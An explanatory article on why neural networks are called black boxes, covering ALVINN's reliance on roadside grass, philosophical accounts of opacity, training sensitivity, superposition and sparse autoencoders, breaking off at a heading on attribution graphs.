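# Neural networks as black boxes: opacity, speed and the limits of human understanding

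## What does it mean to call a neural network a black box?

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple units. The strengths of the connections between units are learned from data rather than written by a programmer. These networks recognise faces, translate text, help read medical scans and produce the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers, journalists and regulators often call them black boxes, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out, but not why one led to the other. The phrase is an odd fit in one respect, because anyone with a copy of a network can print every number in it and record every step of its arithmetic. Even with all of that information, they may still be unable to say why the network gave a particular answer.

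### How an input becomes a decision

The basic part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function that keeps the result within bounds. The result is the unit's activation. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ has the activation

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

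where f is the fixed function and b is a constant that works like one more weight. Suppose a unit has two inputs, 0.8 and −0.5, with weights of 1.5 and −2, and that b is zero. The sum is 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2. A common choice of f, the hyperbolic tangent, squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, and it turns 2.2 into about 0.98. The weights, together with constants such as b, are the network's parameters. They stay the same from one input to the next once training is over, while the activations change with every input.

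The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and one or more hidden layers lie between them. One small example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built around 1990, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, to steer a modified Chevrolet van. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes how the computer first shrinks the picture from a video camera to 30 by 32 pixels and gives each pixel a brightness between −1 and +1. These 960 numbers are the activations of the input layer. Every input unit connects to each of four hidden units, and every hidden unit connects to each of 30 output units, which represent steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The computer uses the formula above to calculate the four hidden activations, then the 30 output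 activations from those four. The output units with the highest activations determine the steering command.

One such run from input to output is a forward pass. ALVINN's forward pass involves very few numbers by present standards. Waibel counts 3,994 weights in the lecture slides *ALVINN*.

Nobody chose those 3,994 values. During training a person drove the van, the camera supplied the pictures, and the person's own steering supplied the right answer for each picture. After each forward pass the training program measured the error, meaning the gap between the network's output and the right answer. It then worked backwards through the layers to calculate, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. This calculation goes by the name of back-propagation. Finally the program moved every weight a small step in the direction that lowered the error:

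w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which E changes with the weight w, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Repeating this over many examples is called gradient descent. ALVINN could steer the van by itself after less than five minutes of this training, and it drove at up to 55 miles per hour on some roads.

Today's networks have many more layers and more varied kinds of unit, but the basic ingredients are the same. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) says that they have millions of parameters and sometimes trillions. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It outputs a score for each token that could come next, rather than steering directions, and makes one forward pass for every token it writes.

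### Where the term comes from

The phrase "black box" came to neural networks from engineering. Its exact origin is disputed, but the media scholar Andreas Sudmann reports in *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence* that the historian Philipp von Hilgers has traced it to the Second World War and the magnetron, a device that generated microwaves for radar. After the war it became a standard term in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, gave it a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He started from a problem in electrical engineering in which an engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals, may apply any voltages and shocks to it, and has to deduce what he can about its contents. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, added a definition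 to the 1961 edition of his own book on the subject, describing a black box as a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation, but for which we need not have any information about the structure that performs it.

In this original sense the problem is the lid. Nothing in Wiener's definition implies that the contents are hard to understand, and a sealed box might hold nothing more than a single resistor. Later writers stretched the term. The sociologist Bruno Latour applied it to any technology that works so well that people attend only to its inputs and outputs and stop thinking about what happens in between. (The flight recorder in an aircraft shares the name, but investigators open that box precisely in order to find out what happened.)

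By Wiener's standard, a computer program is not a black box. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1976 that neither machines nor programs are black boxes, because people have designed them and "we can open them up and look inside". Sudmann opens his essay on deep learning, the use of networks with several hidden layers, with this remark, where it reads as a challenge to the idea of an opaque network.

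The remark rests on two properties that went together in 1976, being open to inspection and being designed by people. Most AI programs of the time consisted of rules that people had written, so a reader who opened one found steps that somebody had intended. A neural network is just as open to inspection, but people design only part of it. They choose the number of layers, the function f and the training procedure, and gradient descent sets the weights. Roland Memisevic, a deep learning researcher whom Sudmann quotes, points out that one can record and measure everything in an artificial network down to the smallest detail, which nobody can do with a brain. He adds that the interplay of so many units, all active at once, is still difficult to understand. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), the computer scientist Jeff Clune said that people are no closer to understanding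 the networks they make than to understanding a human brain. Clune sounds more pessimistic partly because he was talking about understanding, whereas Memisevic's optimism is mostly about measurement.

### The driving network and the grass

The difference between measuring and understanding had practical consequences for Pomerleau. By his later account in Scientific American, he was riding in a Humvee in 1991 while his network steered. The drive seemed to go well until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved to one side, and he avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. It turned out that the network had been using the grassy roadside to judge the road's direction, and the appearance of the bridge disrupted its steering.

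Pomerleau explains the mechanics in his thesis. Each network trained on less than two miles of road. On one multi-lane highway, the strip to the left of the road was grass for the entire training stretch and appeared as a dark triangle in the top left corner of the picture. When the vehicle drifted left, the triangle grew and the correct response was to steer right, so the triangle's size predicted the correct response very well. Gradient descent reduces error using whatever patterns in the examples predict the answer, and here it put large weights on the pixels in the upper corners and small ones on most of the centre and bottom of the picture. On a bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass. Elsewhere a guardrail did, and it appeared as a bright triangle where the training pictures had always had a dark one.

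Pomerleau tested the network on 180 pictures, 32 of which showed a guardrail. The average steering error on those 32 was more than double the average for the full set, and he concluded that the network would have driven off the road there and crashed. It had performed well on ordinary stretches of road, with no sign that it would fail near a guardrail.

According to the magazine, Pomerleau found the cause by testing the network's responses to a large number of visual stimuli. The thesis explains this particular failure with a picture of the weights. For each hidden unit, he drew a grid in the shape of the camera image, with one square for each weight: white for positive, black for negative and grey for close to zero. Strong blacks and whites in the upper corners showed that the network was using those parts of the image to steer. The method suited this network unusually well because it had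 only four hidden units and its weights could be laid out in the same pattern as the image.

His first remedy was to add random noise to every pixel during training, a common way to stop a network from depending on accidental features of its examples, but every amount he tried made the steering worse. The noise blotted out the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass as the only distinct feature. He then added artificial patches that imitated objects such as guardrails and other cars coming into view or disappearing. After this training, the error on the guardrail pictures was not significantly different from the error on the test set as a whole. Explaining why the noise had backfired required knowing about the grass, because the error figures alone could not show the cause.

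Pomerleau's second technique, which he called sensitivity analysis, is closer to the magazine's description. He moved and rotated a road in the input image step by step and recorded each hidden unit's activation. He then multiplied that activation by the unit's weight to the correct output unit to find how much the hidden unit contributed to the right answer. In one network, two of the four hidden units appeared to work against the correct steering direction on almost every road. When he repeated the calculation for an incorrect direction, he found that the same two units were suppressing that direction's output. This had not been clear from the picture of the weights or the record of activations.

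A central claim of Pomerleau's thesis is that "Artificial neural networks are not just black boxes." The evidence for this is good in ALVINN's case, though even there the analysis only partly succeeded. Some large weights in one diagram remained "puzzling" to Pomerleau, and he acknowledged that sensitivity analysis needs a task whose inputs vary smoothly along a few known dimensions. Road position and orientation meet that condition, but he expected useful dimensions to be harder to find in other fields, such as speech or handwriting recognition.

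### Access, expertise and understanding

Pomerleau had built ALVINN himself, had all of its weights and knew the mathematics. A stranger in the passenger seat would have had none of these advantages, and would also have called the system a black box. Using one phrase for such different situations causes much confusion. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity that people often confuse in public debate.

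Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company or government hides its system to protect a trade secret or avoid scrutiny. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people affected by a system cannot read code and mathematics. The third arises from machine learning itself, through a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and what she calls "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". A court order could end the secrecy, and a course or a hired expert could make up for the illiteracy, but neither would have shown Pomerleau that his driving network was relying on the grass beside the road.

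Neural networks can be opaque even when secrecy and lack of skill play no part. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel describes a plan to let neural networks sort particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva. The detectors register some 600 million collisions a second, and the sorting procedure discards all but about 100 of them. Physicists would own the networks and could inspect every weight, yet they could not reconstruct why one collision counted as interesting and another did not. Some of them called the change "a nightmare". Similarly, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York built Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from patient records and does surprisingly well at picking up early signs of schizophrenia. Sudmann quotes Joel Dudley, who directed the school's work on biomedical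 informatics, as saying, "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work."

People still mix these situations up. In November 2026 the physicist Barak Shoshany asked a university audience which groups fully understand how modern AI systems such as GPT and Claude work. The options included computer scientists, employees of the big laboratories and two named pioneers. The answer on his slide was that AIs are black boxes and that no one fully understands them. James Henry, an independent researcher who was in the room, agrees in his blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026) that no one does, but objects that the answer combines two separate claims. Someone who uses a language model through a company's programming interface can only send and receive text, so for that person the model is a black box in Wiener's sense, but someone who has the weights can read the model's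 internal state layer by layer. Henry compares this second person to biologists who study the worm *C. elegans*. They have had a complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what it does and why.

Henry concludes that neither the worm nor the language model should be called a black box. He is right by Wiener's definition, but most researchers now use the phrase more loosely, so the dispute is partly about a word. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, explains that people now call networks black boxes because their inner workings elude understanding, even though the networks are "structurally transparent". He also notes that this is unusual. A physicist's equations model something physical and may fail to match it. A neural network consists of mathematics and code, so a researcher who has the code has the network itself, and the difficulty is understanding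 it.

Creel leaves secrecy and lack of expertise aside and asks what skilled people with full access might still not know. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the general rules by which the system as a whole turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

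Each can be present without the others. Cosmologists knew which calculation two of their standard software packages were supposed to perform, but they discovered coding errors only when a team ran both and compared the results. Correct code can also go wrong in a single run, as when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope.

A neural network is fairly transparent in two of the three senses. Its code is usually short and clear, and a researcher can log a run in full. Creel observes that someone with the weights and the input could trace how every unit responds to a new image, at least in a smaller network, and so predict how the network will classify it. A forward pass through ALVINN takes about 4,000 multiplications, which a person with a calculator could finish in about eleven hours at ten seconds each. That person would have checked every step and would know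 which way the van was going to turn, but would probably have no idea that the steering depended on grass. The network lacks what Creel calls functional transparency. She adds that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that the learning produces. Researchers know the first very well because they wrote it, but they lack a comparable grasp of the second.

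Here, opacity means that a person does not know why a system gives the outputs it does, even with access to its weights and the expertise to read them. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything about it that matters for knowledge. The same network can therefore be more opaque to its users than to its makers, and can become less opaque over time. Whether some of this opacity could never be removed by anyone is a separate question.

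Creel's pair of algorithms also suggests two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity is not knowing why a trained network gives a particular output, for example why the Humvee swerved at the bridge. Learning opacity is not knowing why training produced this network and not another, for example why gradient descent produced one that relied on the grass when the lane markings were also in view. Pomerleau answered both questions for a network with four hidden units.

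## Why can a decision not be read from the network's parameters?

Pomerleau could see from a picture of his network's weights that it relied on grass, but that method does not suit most networks. Some of the reasons appear even in a network small enough to work out by hand.

### A network with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Its task is to output 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. Two hidden units and one output unit are enough:

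h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Here max(0, z) replaces any negative number with zero and leaves other numbers alone. It does the job that the hyperbolic tangent did in the earlier example, and it is very common in modern networks. There are only four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
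| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This network is easy to explain. The unit h₁ counts the inputs that are on. The unit h₂ stays at zero unless both inputs are on, in which case the output unit subtracts it twice, cancelling the count of two.

Now multiply both of h₁'s incoming weights by 5 and divide its outgoing weight by 5. The unit's activation becomes five times as large for every input, but the output unit takes only a fifth of it, so y stays the same. Any positive number would work in place of 5. Then swap the two hidden units, so that h₂ comes first in the list. The parameters before and after are as follows:

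| | First hidden unit: weights, constant | Second hidden unit: weights, constant | Weights to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, −1 | 1, −2 |
| After | 1, 1, −1 | 5, 5, 0 | −2, 0.2 |

The function is the same even though six of the eight numbers have changed. The weights of 5 in the second row have the same effect on the output as the weights of 1 did before, although their size might suggest that they matter most. A single weight therefore has no meaning on its own, because its effect depends on the weights that come before and after it.

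The number of equivalent versions of a network grows very quickly with the number of hidden units. Ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, even without rescaling. Søgaard uses this kind of count in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* to show how hard it can be to decide whether two networks have learned the same function.

Two networks can also give the same answers by different methods. Consider this one:

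h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

This network measures the difference between the inputs, whereas the original network counts them. Both networks are right in all four cases, but when each input is 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. The parameters determine which method a network uses, but a reader has to work it out from all of them together.

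### Scale, and what large programs have that networks lack

Working out a decision by hand becomes much harder in a large network. Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter in every forward pass. Each weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the model needs about 140 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would take about 4,400 years to check a single token, and about 590,000 years to check an answer of 100 words.

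These figures rule out checking by hand, but a long calculation can still be easy to understand. Adding up a billion bank balances takes about a billion operations, and the result is just the total.

An operating system can run to tens of millions of lines of code, more than any one programmer is likely to read. But if the printer stops working, a programmer can go to the code that handles printing, read functions whose names describe what they do, consult the design documents and ignore nearly everything else. This is possible because people divided the program into named parts so that others could find their way around it. Gradient descent, which sets a neural network's parameters, only lowers the error, and nothing in it favours a division into parts that people would recognise.

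A good description can make a system predictable even when it has an enormous number of parts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict how hard the air will push on a piston, without tracking individual molecules. Researchers have no equally general description of what a trained network does. Beisbart (2026), a philosopher of science, counts the current lack of informative higher-level descriptions as a partial cause of the difficulties that people call opacity.

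Some researchers are more optimistic. The forum post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* credits a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin with significantly improving the understanding of how networks work. But the book's theory mainly describes how networks of a given design typically behave, so Pomerleau could not have used it to discover that his particular network was relying on grass.

### Why the parts resist names

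Examining a network's units one at a time often fails to show what each one represents because of distributed representation, in which the network stores a concept as a pattern across many units and uses each unit for many concepts.

Suppose that two units, a and b, represent whether an object is red and whether it is round, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

a = red + round

b = red − round

A red square gives units a and b the activations (1, 1), a blue ball gives (1, −1), a red ball gives (2, 0) and a blue square gives (0, 0). Both properties can still be recovered, since half of a + b gives the colour and half of a − b gives the shape. But b is zero for both the red ball and the blue square, which share neither colour nor shape, so someone who watched b alone would find no single property that it stands for. Real networks mix far more concepts across far more units, and they may even represent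 more concepts than they have units, which is known as superposition.

Non-linearity is a further obstacle. In a linear formula, each input adds a fixed amount for each unit of its value, whatever the other inputs are doing, so the contributions can be listed separately. Removing the two max functions from the counting network would make it linear:

y = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 − x₁ − x₂

This formula is easier to read, but it gives 2 when both inputs are off, so it no longer computes XOR. No linear formula can. The constant must be zero for the output to be 0 when both inputs are off. Both weights must then be 1 for the output to be 1 when only one input is on, so the output is 2 instead of 0 when both are on.

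Because of the max functions, the effect of one input can depend on another. Switching on x₁ raises the output from 0 to 1 if x₂ is off, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if x₂ is on. So no single number describes how much x₁ contributes in general. A person can list all the cases for two inputs, but thirty on/off inputs have more than a billion combinations.

### Which property is to blame?

Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among researchers who try to make AI explainable. On this view, opacity is an intrinsic property of machine learning systems, a by-product of their inner complexity and their sub-symbolic nature, meaning that they compute with numbers that do not individually stand for concepts. This leaves open which of the two makes a network opaque, and a method that removes the wrong one will leave the network as opaque as before.

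Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, considers five properties that nearly all deep networks share and asks which of them are sufficient for two kinds of opacity. His inference-opacity is close to prediction opacity, and his training-opacity is a form of learning opacity. He illustrates the difference with a doctor explaining a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or could say that the patient's symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer.

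His test is to start with a small model that people already understand, add one property and see whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a property from a deep network instead could mislead, because the network might stay opaque for other reasons even if that property was part of the problem.

Søgaard uses two starting models. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules that a program learns from data. A Naive Bayes classifier estimates from the training data how strongly each feature points to each answer, then combines these estimates as if the features were independent. His results are as follows:

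| Property | What it means | Sufficient for prediction opacity? | Sufficient for learning opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It computes with values on a continuous scale | No | No |
| Non-linearity | Its output is not a simple weighted sum of its inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its internal variables have no defined meaning | No | No |
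| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data, in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the order is guaranteed not to affect the result |

Continuity, non-linearity and instrumentality fail to explain opacity because small, clear models can have these properties. Naive Bayes uses probabilities, which are continuous. One of his decision trees outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. This is XOR again, since the output is 1 when exactly one of "blue" and "cylindrical" is true, and people can easily follow the tree even though it is non-linear. On instrumentality, he argues that a hidden unit that combines two inputs is no more mysterious than the concept of mass, which is shorthand for volume multiplied by density.

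To show that size is sufficient, he imagines a Naive Bayes classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. If a review has eight positive words and four negative ones, a rough explanation is that the positive words outweigh the negative ones. A long enough review has more relevant words than a person can keep in mind. Size does not cause learning opacity in this model, because each parameter is a statistic that anyone can recompute from the training data.

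Training is incremental and may adjust even a network's only two parameters thousands or millions of times, in an order that nobody records. But this history does not affect how hard the network's predictions are to understand. A random draw of weights could, by a remote coincidence, produce an exact copy of a trained network without any training, and the copy would be just as hard to understand as the original.

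Søgaard's argument is convincing against anyone who blames continuity or non-linearity alone, but it is weaker as a case for blaming size. A model that adds up a billion inputs, each with a weight of 1, has a billion parameters but can be explained in one line. Søgaard could reply that learned models rarely have such a regular pattern. That is surely true, but then models are opaque because they are large and have no short description. He comes close to this view when he says that one design may need a million parameters to express what another expresses in a thousand.

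Testing one property at a time may also miss causes that work only in combination. In the counting network, the hidden unit h₂ needs both inputs, so switching on one at a time would never activate it. Søgaard anticipates the objection that networks are opaque because they have all five properties at once. He replies that some deep networks lack one or more of them. He also points to online random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. They share size, instrumentality and incrementality with deep networks, yet people usually consider their predictions transparent. This second example is hard to reconcile with his own claim that size is sufficient for opacity. He has also found no small model in the literature whose predictions are opaque, and proposes as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. If he is right, size is necessary for prediction opacity, but this would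 not show that it is sufficient.

The philosopher John Zerilli calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect it piece by piece. He ties intelligibility to linearity. Søgaard rightly objects that small decision trees are non-linear but clear, though the distinction between fathomable and intelligible models still holds. A Naive Bayes model with a million parameters is too big to contemplate at once, but its user can still look up one word and see which class it favors. In a deep network, the user learns almost nothing by looking up one weight.

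If size is the problem, the obvious remedy is to make the network smaller. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with only a small loss of performance, but as Søgaard points out, a network of a million parameters would still have 50,000 left. The 70-billion-parameter model would have 3.5 billion. He therefore recommends looking for a much smaller model that approximates the original, and treats this as a problem of minimising

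Σ ℓ(yₐ, yₒ) + λk

Here yₒ is the original network's output for a given input, yₐ is the approximation's output, and ℓ measures the gap between them, summed over many inputs. The approximation has k non-zero parameters, and λ sets the penalty for each one. A higher λ gives a shorter but less accurate summary of the network. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings* in one page or in half a page.

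The formula rewards agreement between outputs, but an explanation must also describe how the network produces them. The counting network and the difference network give the same outputs in all four XOR cases. If only those cases were tested, either network would pass as a summary of the other under the formula, even though it would describe the wrong method.

### What was learned, as opposed to how

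Even a complete account of the computation may leave out something people want to know. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) set Søgaard's distinction beside another from the philosophy of science, between opacity about how a deep network learns and opacity about what it learns. What it learns is the patterns in the data that it relies on. Pomerleau's network relied on the dark triangle of grass.

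Physicists have investigated what information a network uses without examining its weights. In *What is the Machine Learning?*, Chang and colleagues (2018) studied networks that had to pick out signs of a hypothetical new particle among simulated collisions. They chose one physical quantity, such as the particle's mass, and reweighted the data so that every value of that quantity was equally common. The quantity then carried no information about which collisions showed signs of the particle, and the researchers checked how much worse the network performed.

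In one version of the physics, the network could not tell the two sorts of collision apart once the researchers removed the information about mass. In another version, it still did better than guessing until they also removed a second quantity, which describes the angles at which particles fly off, so it had evidently been using both.

This experiment complicates the claim that a network's predictions are opaque because of its size. The physicists learned what a network relied on without shrinking it or following its arithmetic. However, they already knew which quantities might matter and could test them one by one. This method would have been much harder to use if the network had learned a pattern with no name in physics.

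### Why training produced this network and not another

The procedure that produces a network is far simpler than the network. A program that defines a network and trains it to recognise objects can take fewer than 100 lines of code, while the resulting network may have millions of weights. Much of the added complexity comes from the training data. The same code can produce a network that recognises animals or one that recognises road signs, depending on the pictures used to train it. Some neuroscientists suspect that the rules of brain development and learning will likewise be easier to understand than the connections they produce.

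Even people who know the code perfectly struggle to predict what it will produce. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, compare training to complex natural systems such as weather and animal populations. Their notion of learning opacity is broader than Søgaard's and covers any lack of understanding of how the weights change during training, including why some runs settle quickly and others never do. They trace this opacity to feedback and to sensitivity to starting conditions and context.

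A simple formula from population biology illustrates sensitivity to starting conditions:

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Ten repetitions give about 0.530 when they start from 0.51 and about 0.996 when they start from 0.52. In a neural network, the starting conditions are the initial weights, which a program usually draws at random. If training on the four XOR cases happened to begin at the weights of either the counting network or the difference network, it would stay there, because the error is already zero and gradient descent has nothing to correct. The same data and training code could therefore produce two networks that give different outputs for the input (0.5, 0.5).

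Stein and Raidl argue that, in practice, the precise initial weights matter less than the distribution from which the program draws them. They cite experiments by Glorot and Bengio (2010) in which test error differed by up to 12 percentage points between two distributions of the same type with different settings. In a 2015 experiment by He and colleagues, a network failed to settle on a solution with one distribution but succeeded with another that differed in a single setting.

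Saturation is part of the explanation. The unit in the earlier example had a weighted sum of 2.2, which the hyperbolic tangent turned into about 0.98. The curve is nearly flat there, with a slope of about 0.05, compared with 1 at zero. Because back-propagation multiplies by this slope, the corrections to the unit's incoming weights are about a twentieth of what they would be with a slope of 1. If the initial weights put many units in this position, training can become very slow.

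Feedback arises because each weight's correction depends on the other weights, which are also changing. In the XOR network, for example, rescaling reduced h₁'s outgoing weight from 1 to 0.2. Back-propagation multiplies each incoming weight's correction by the outgoing weight, so the next example that produced an error would move the incoming weights only a fifth as far. It would move the outgoing weight five times as far, because that correction is proportional to h₁'s activation, which is now five times larger. The original and rescaled networks would therefore learn different things from the same example, although they currently compute the same function.

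Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey, where the number of prey limits how many hunts succeed, and the hunts reduce the number of prey. They suspect that such loops help to explain why researchers have found no manageable formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop. Researchers instead have to generalise from experiments, which brings the usual statistical problems. Some findings about networks have failed to replicate.

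A network's parameters depend on its training data, including the order in which it receives them. Bengio and colleagues (2009) trained a network to classify shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. How well it later classified new shapes depended on whether they used this order and when they made the switch. Koh and Liang (2017) imperceptibly altered a single training image, and the resulting network changed its answer for 16 of 30 test images. The result shows that looking at the training data may not reveal what a network will learn from them, although a typical image may have less influence than this deliberately altered one.

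Stein and Raidl disagree with Søgaard about whether better records would help. Søgaard thinks we can find out what led a network to its function if we have the training history, but not otherwise. Stein and Raidl reply that researchers already have full access to the training code, the data and the settings, and still cannot predict even roughly how a run will go. A recording of every weight at every step would be a larger version of the logged forward pass. It would show what happened, which is useful for finding faults, but would not explain why the network came to rely on one pattern when another would have worked.

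Stein and Raidl conclude from this that some learning opacity may be irreducible, because removing its sources would change how networks learn. Their evidence supports a more modest claim about what researchers can currently foresee. The population formula is just as sensitive to its starting point, yet mathematicians can calculate precisely how often its values will fall in any given range over the long run. Stein and Raidl themselves see promise in looking for the right level of coarse-graining, which means describing a network by a few broad quantities instead of its individual weights.

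## How much can researchers now read inside a network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Like Pomerleau, they have access to every weight and activation, but their networks have thousands or millions of hidden units instead of four. For years, many of them thought individual units were a poor place to start because so many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped establish that view published an essay rejecting it.

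### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Some neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network that early researchers in the field used as a standard test case. Neuron 55 in layer 4e, one of the network's late layers, responded strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

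Researchers had two main ways of finding out what a neuron responded to. They could run a large collection of pictures through the network and look at the ones that activated the neuron most. They could also use feature visualisation, which uses the mathematics of training to adjust a picture instead of the network's weights. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and alters the pixels to raise it. After many rounds, the noise has turned into a picture that activates the neuron strongly.

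Polysemantic neurons make a network's decisions harder to explain. When neuron 55 is active, a researcher cannot tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car, and the same doubt affects every later unit that takes input from it.

A unit can respond to several concepts even when the network has enough units to give each concept its own. In the earlier example with a red ball and a blue square, two units stored two concepts, yet each unit responded to both. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes such cases from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, because some neurons must respond to more than one concept when there are more concepts than neurons, but a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition.

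### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two units, a and b, and needs to keep track of three concepts: cat, car and poem. The two activations can be drawn as a point on a flat sheet of paper. If the network gives each concept its own direction on the sheet, the best it can do is to space the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)  car = (−0.5, 0.87)  poem = (−0.5, −0.87)

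To check whether a concept is present, a later unit multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's direction, adds the two products and replaces any negative result with zero. The results are as follows:

| Concepts present | a | b | Cat reading | Car reading | Poem reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Poem | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
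| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are correct when only one concept is present. When two appear together, they interfere, and each reading drops to half its correct value. When all three appear, they cancel out and every reading is zero. Packing concepts together this way therefore works only if they seldom occur at the same time. Most concepts meet this condition. Few pages of text mention both cats and carburettors, for example.

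A space of 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but an enormous number that are nearly perpendicular and would interfere only slightly.

In this example, unit a responds positively to one of the three concepts and negatively to the other two. A researcher looking only at unit a would call it polysemantic and could not guess from the concepts' meanings why they share a unit. Cats and poems are together only because there was space. This arbitrariness made the superposition hypothesis so discouraging. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on InceptionV1, wrote in a 2024 update from Anthropic that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important open problem.

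### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

If a network has packed its concepts together, a second network may be able to separate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input with only a few of its hidden units active at a time.

Researchers first run the original network on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. Each recording is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder converts it into a much longer list, f, whose entries go by the name of features, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

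f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version, and W, V, b and c are parameters that the autoencoder learns. Each column of V is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

The penalty separates the concepts. In the two-dimensional example, an autoencoder could describe the point for "car" using features that lie along the axes of the paper. It would need 0.5 of a "minus a" feature and 0.87 of a "plus b" feature, for a total of 1.37. With a feature pointing in the car direction, it needs only 1 of that feature, so the penalty is lower. (This assumes that all directions have the same length, which researchers usually enforce because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the penalty by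 stretching its directions.) Over many examples, gradient descent therefore favours the three directions the network uses to store the concepts, even though nobody specified them in advance.

Finally, people or language models label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. They can then test the label by raising or lowering the feature's activation in the original network and watching how the output changes.

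The lists can be very long. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, describes a closely related tool in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. It built the tool for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers that represents each token with 768 numbers. The tool has 64 features for each of those numbers, or 49,152 per layer and 589,824 in all.

Sparse autoencoders have produced many features with recognisable meanings, but they only approximately reconstruct a network's activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations with the reconstructed ones usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The model evidently relies heavily on what the autoencoder leaves out. That estimate was for an autoencoder at a single layer,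 and an explanation that spans several layers needs several autoencoders. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, also cites AxBench, a set of tests on finding and steering concepts in language models, where sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. Features that look meaningful are weak evidence in any case, since the method can produce them even from networks with random weights.

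### How an attribution graph traces one answer

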